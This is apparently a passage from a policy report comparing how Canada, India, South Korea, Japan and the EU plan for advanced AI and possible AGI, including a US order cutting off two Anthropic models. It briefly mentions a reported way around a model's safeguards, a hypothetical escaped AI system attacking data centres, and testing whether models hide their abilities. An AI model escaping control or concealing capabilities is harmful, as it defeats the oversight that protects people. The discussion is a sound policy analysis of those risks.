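The strategy gives no price for the supercomputer. It also includes no budget for inspectors, although the government acknowledges that AI will make important decisions about hiring and lending, and promises new laws on privacy and online safety. Canada spent most of the money on helping firms use and sell AI, rather than on the inspectors or testers that the two officials disagreed about.

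The document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government comes closest when it promises to work with frontier developers and allies to protect Canadians against cyber and national security threats from "advanced AI systems". The safety institute will use its C$50 million to track new risks, do research and test models. The government also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It treats this view as a symptom of low trust and poor training, and doesn't discuss whether those Canadians might be right.

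Conservatives and independent experts called Canada's AI strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, points out that it has no firm dates for safety regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (November 2026) reports critics' objections that the measures are largely voluntary and that nobody is in charge of national security across the whole plan. Critics also question the assumption that people who learn about AI will come to trust it. Someone who learns in a free course how often chatbots invent facts may reasonably trust them less.

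The Canadian government was soon spending more on advanced AI than the strategy had suggested. In September 2026 a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports that when Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was asked a few days later whether AI posed an existential risk, he answered, "We take all the risks seriously." The same day he announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. LawZero will use the money to develop a new form of advanced AI meant to be safe by design (LawZero, 2026).

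The grant is up to six times what the safety institute received in June, though Germany will pay part of it. Both governments could defend it without mentioning AGI, since hospitals also want reliable AI. But Bengio has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, so Canada is helping to pay for work on a danger that its strategy doesn't mention.

### India, South Korea, Japan and the EU

India's 2018 strategy defined general AI and superintelligence in its introduction, then made recommendations about farms, clinics, schools, cities and transport. The government's *Economic Survey* of January 2026 argued that India should favour small models for particular tasks over an expensive contest to build the largest ones. The government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has about $1.25 billion over five years. It spends the largest share on computing power for start-ups and researchers,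 and also funds models that work in Indian languages.

India loses little by this approach if AGI is decades away. If AGI is close, India is unusually exposed, because its technology industry employs more than five million people, many of them writing software or doing office work for foreign companies. Useful AI applications, such as farming apps, wouldn't make up for the wages those workers could lose.

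In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, and gave them chips, data and money. It drops teams as the contest goes on. Naver, which runs the country's most popular search engine, was among the first to be dropped, in January 2026, because its model reused parts of Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme, by contrast, had built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen two months earlier.

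In February 2025, South Korean officials proposed an AGI research programme worth about 1 trillion won, or roughly $700 million. Four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, and at that rate they would spend $700 million in less than ten hours. The South Korean programme could still be useful, because researchers can have good ideas on a small budget, but it is too small to be a plausible plan to reach AGI first.

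Japan combines adoption with testing. Its 2025 AI law doesn't mention AGI and has no penalties, and its ministers want Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. But Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, three months after Britain, and the cabinet's plan of December 2025 would eventually enlarge it from about 30 people to about 200. People who have learned to test a bank's chatbot could later help to test whether a model hides its abilities, so Japan could shift its focus toward AGI without starting a new institution.

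The European Commission gave AGI as a reason for spending in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. It expected the next generation of frontier models to move towards AGI, and argued for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, for which it hoped to raise €20 billion. Its plan for adoption, Apply AI, followed in October with about €1 billion. The larger sum does not necessarily come at the expense of everyday uses, because the Commission expects private investors to provide much of it, and companies could use the same chips for ordinary software. The EU also has binding rules for frontier developers, which it largely kept when it postponed the duties for high-risk AI.

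### Building on a country's own strengths

Many governments are paying for their own chips, data centres and models. In the Brookings commentary *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, Kerry and Mishra (2026) argue that each country should instead start with what it already does well. Norway could use AI to make offshore drilling safer. Bangladesh could use cameras to check the quality of its clothing, then move into more valuable technical fabrics. They praise Singapore for building AI into public services and education instead of treating it as a separate industry.

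Their data cover companies that raised more than $1.5 million between 2014 and 2025. Infrastructure, models, research and governance together received 41.55% of private AI investment, medicine and health care 6.48%, and environmental technology 0.03%. The fields that attracted investment also varied by country, such as financial technology in India and robotics in Japan. In earlier research, Kerry and Mishra found that countries rarely move into industries unrelated to those they already have. They advise governments to pick two or three industries, develop tests for AI in each, and use public purchasing to create demand.

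Canada follows only part of this advice. It has chosen five priority sectors: health, energy and natural resources, transport, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. These cover so much of the economy that they rule out little. Canada is also investing in a supercomputer and in Canadian foundation models.

The data show where investors put their money, but they are weaker evidence of which strategies work, because a country could have attracted investment with a good plan, a bad one or none. The figures also depend on how software sorted the companies. For example, transport received less than 0.01% of the total, which can't include self-driving cars, because they have attracted many billions of dollars.

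The advice also depends on AI not changing too much. Kerry and Mishra expect a country to need five to ten years to move into a neighbouring industry, because it has to train workers and find suppliers. If AGI arrived in that time, Bangladesh might finish installing its cameras just as robots in richer countries became able to sew. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in a roadmap for middle powers that useful economic niches are enough only while AI remains mostly civilian. A country that needed near-frontier AI to defend itself might find that no government would let it buy any.

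### When Washington cut off two models

On 12 June 2026, eight days after Canada published its strategy, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic thought that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

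The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The damage was probably limited, since Anthropic's other models kept working and a law firm in Toronto could have switched to one of them. But the order showed how quickly a foreign government can cut off a service. If a country's hospitals depended on an AGI that had no substitute, three weeks without it could be a disaster.

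A strategy can guard against this kind of dependence without discussing AGI, as Canada's does. Before the order, the Government of Canada had already warned against platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw, and had decided to build some of its own computing capacity.

But a country also depends on foreign decisions about safety. If an American company let a dangerous system escape, Canadian data centres would not protect anyone, and they might be the first things the system attacked. Canada's strategy discusses losing access to AI at length, but it deals only briefly with AI that gets out of control. Leaving out AGI matters most here, because officials who had discussed it would have had to ask what they would do if they faced such a system.

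### Five options, from adoption to treaties

The cheapest option is to use foreign models and regulate how people use them. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that countries such as Britain and Canada should do this instead of competing to build AGI, because models close to the best are good enough for most purposes. If AGI is far away, this is probably the best use of a small budget, especially if Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. A country can also make a difference through regulation even if it has no influence over developers. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that countries without frontier models still greatly influence how advanced AI affects people's lives.

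If AGI is near, adopting foreign models carries a risk that is easy to overlook. Each hospital that reorganises its work around an American model adds to the disruption if Washington next orders access to be restricted. A government can reduce that disruption by requiring essential services to keep a second model available and practise switching to it.

A government can also try to secure its access to foreign models and computing power. Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that a country which aligns itself with the United States or China is betting that its partner will stay willing and able to help. It recommends "informed dependence", in which a government gets the terms in writing, watches for risks and keeps a way out. Some countries have something to bargain with, such as cheap energy in the Gulf or cold weather in Canada, Sweden and Finland, which Chatham House mentions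 because it makes data centres easier to cool. The Netherlands has more bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Such agreements are worth having if AGI is far away, since they lower prices and prevent surprises. They are less reliable if AGI is close, because a government that thinks its security is at stake will probably break a promise to supply an ally. Contracts did not protect Anthropic's customers either. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that middle powers could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though it admits that this is far beyond what politicians would now consider. An American government that believed AGI was a year away might respond with sanctions or more severe measures.

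Publicly available models offer more modest security. Once a hospital has copied a model's weights onto its own computers, nobody can withdraw them. Canada's strategy supports open-source AI partly for this reason. The hospital would still need foreign chips to run the model, though, and developers might stop releasing new versions.

Building a national model costs more. Canada already has Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. A national model can handle secret documents and serve languages that foreign companies neglect, which makes it worth paying for even if AGI never arrives. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) reports that experts see a case for investing at home even though the biggest developers emerged abroad.

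A national model is a weak defence against being left behind by AGI. On METR's recent trend, a model six months behind the leaders could do programming tasks only about a third as long as those the leaders can do. South Korea's target of 95% of the leading models' performance is harder than it sounds because those models keep improving. The money spent on computing could also be spent on other things. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that computing capacity a government owns is harder for foreigners to restrict but will be smaller and probably more expensive than rented capacity. Meta is investing C$13 billion in a single data centre in Alberta, while Canada has committed about C$2 billion to AI computing.

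Countries that cannot afford to build a frontier model alone could build one together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, argues that countries other than the United States and China have most of the world's top researchers and a good deal of computing power. In an interview introduced by Reed, Leicht puts the cost of an allied frontier model at about $500 billion over four years. If the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada split this in proportion to the size of their economies, Canada would pay a little over $30 billion, nearly twenty times what it is investing through "AI for All". The whole project would still cost less than what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

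The case for a joint model depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in two years, the allies will not yet have agreed where to put the data centres. If it takes thirty, they could wait for today's best methods to become cheap. The project makes most sense if AGI arrives somewhere in between, though it would still add another competitor to a race that might already be dangerous. Airbus shows that governments can succeed at such a project, and how long it may take. France and Germany launched it in 1969 to compete with American aircraft makers, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

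Smaller joint projects are easier to justify. Canada and Germany formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share models, computing power and safety standards, and their grant to LawZero shows they can fund work together. A Brookings paper on middle powers suggests that governments should also promise to buy from each other's companies. A Canadian company with a guaranteed German customer could borrow more easily, whether or not AGI arrives.

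The last option is to press for international rules. This costs little money but needs the most cooperation of the five options, and it is the only one that could affect whether anyone builds AGI. Burnham's Manchester Compact is one attempt. Before a summit between Canada and the EU in Montreal, Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, backed a proposal for a charter in which Canada and the EU would defend their independence and work together on essential technologies. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, argued that they should use the summit to jointly insist on a way to find out about the most capable models, which are often unreleased.

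Bello's proposal would help on either timeline. A company's report that its unreleased model can break into power grids would be useful to Canada even if AI then stopped improving. Canada and the EU have some leverage because developers want to sell to their combined population of nearly 500 million. But a threat to block sales is weak against a company that plans to keep the model for itself.

Governments can find it difficult even to agree on vocabulary. Bello reports that the US government has been pressing others to say "super intelligence", but that the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee instead used "advanced intelligence technologies" in an October statement. She objects that if every system is called a superintelligence, the word can no longer mark the point at which stricter checks should begin.

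Some Canadians want their government to be much more ambitious. At a conference in Ottawa in November, the law professor and former MP Craig Scott called for a response to AI's risks on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expands on the proposal in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026). Canada could not build such a response alone, but it has led other countries towards a treaty before. In 1997 it hosted the signing of a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which about 160 countries now belong to. The United States, China and Russia never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five European countries near its border decided that keeping the ban was too dangerous, and left. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness from the start, because nearly every leading developer would be outside it.
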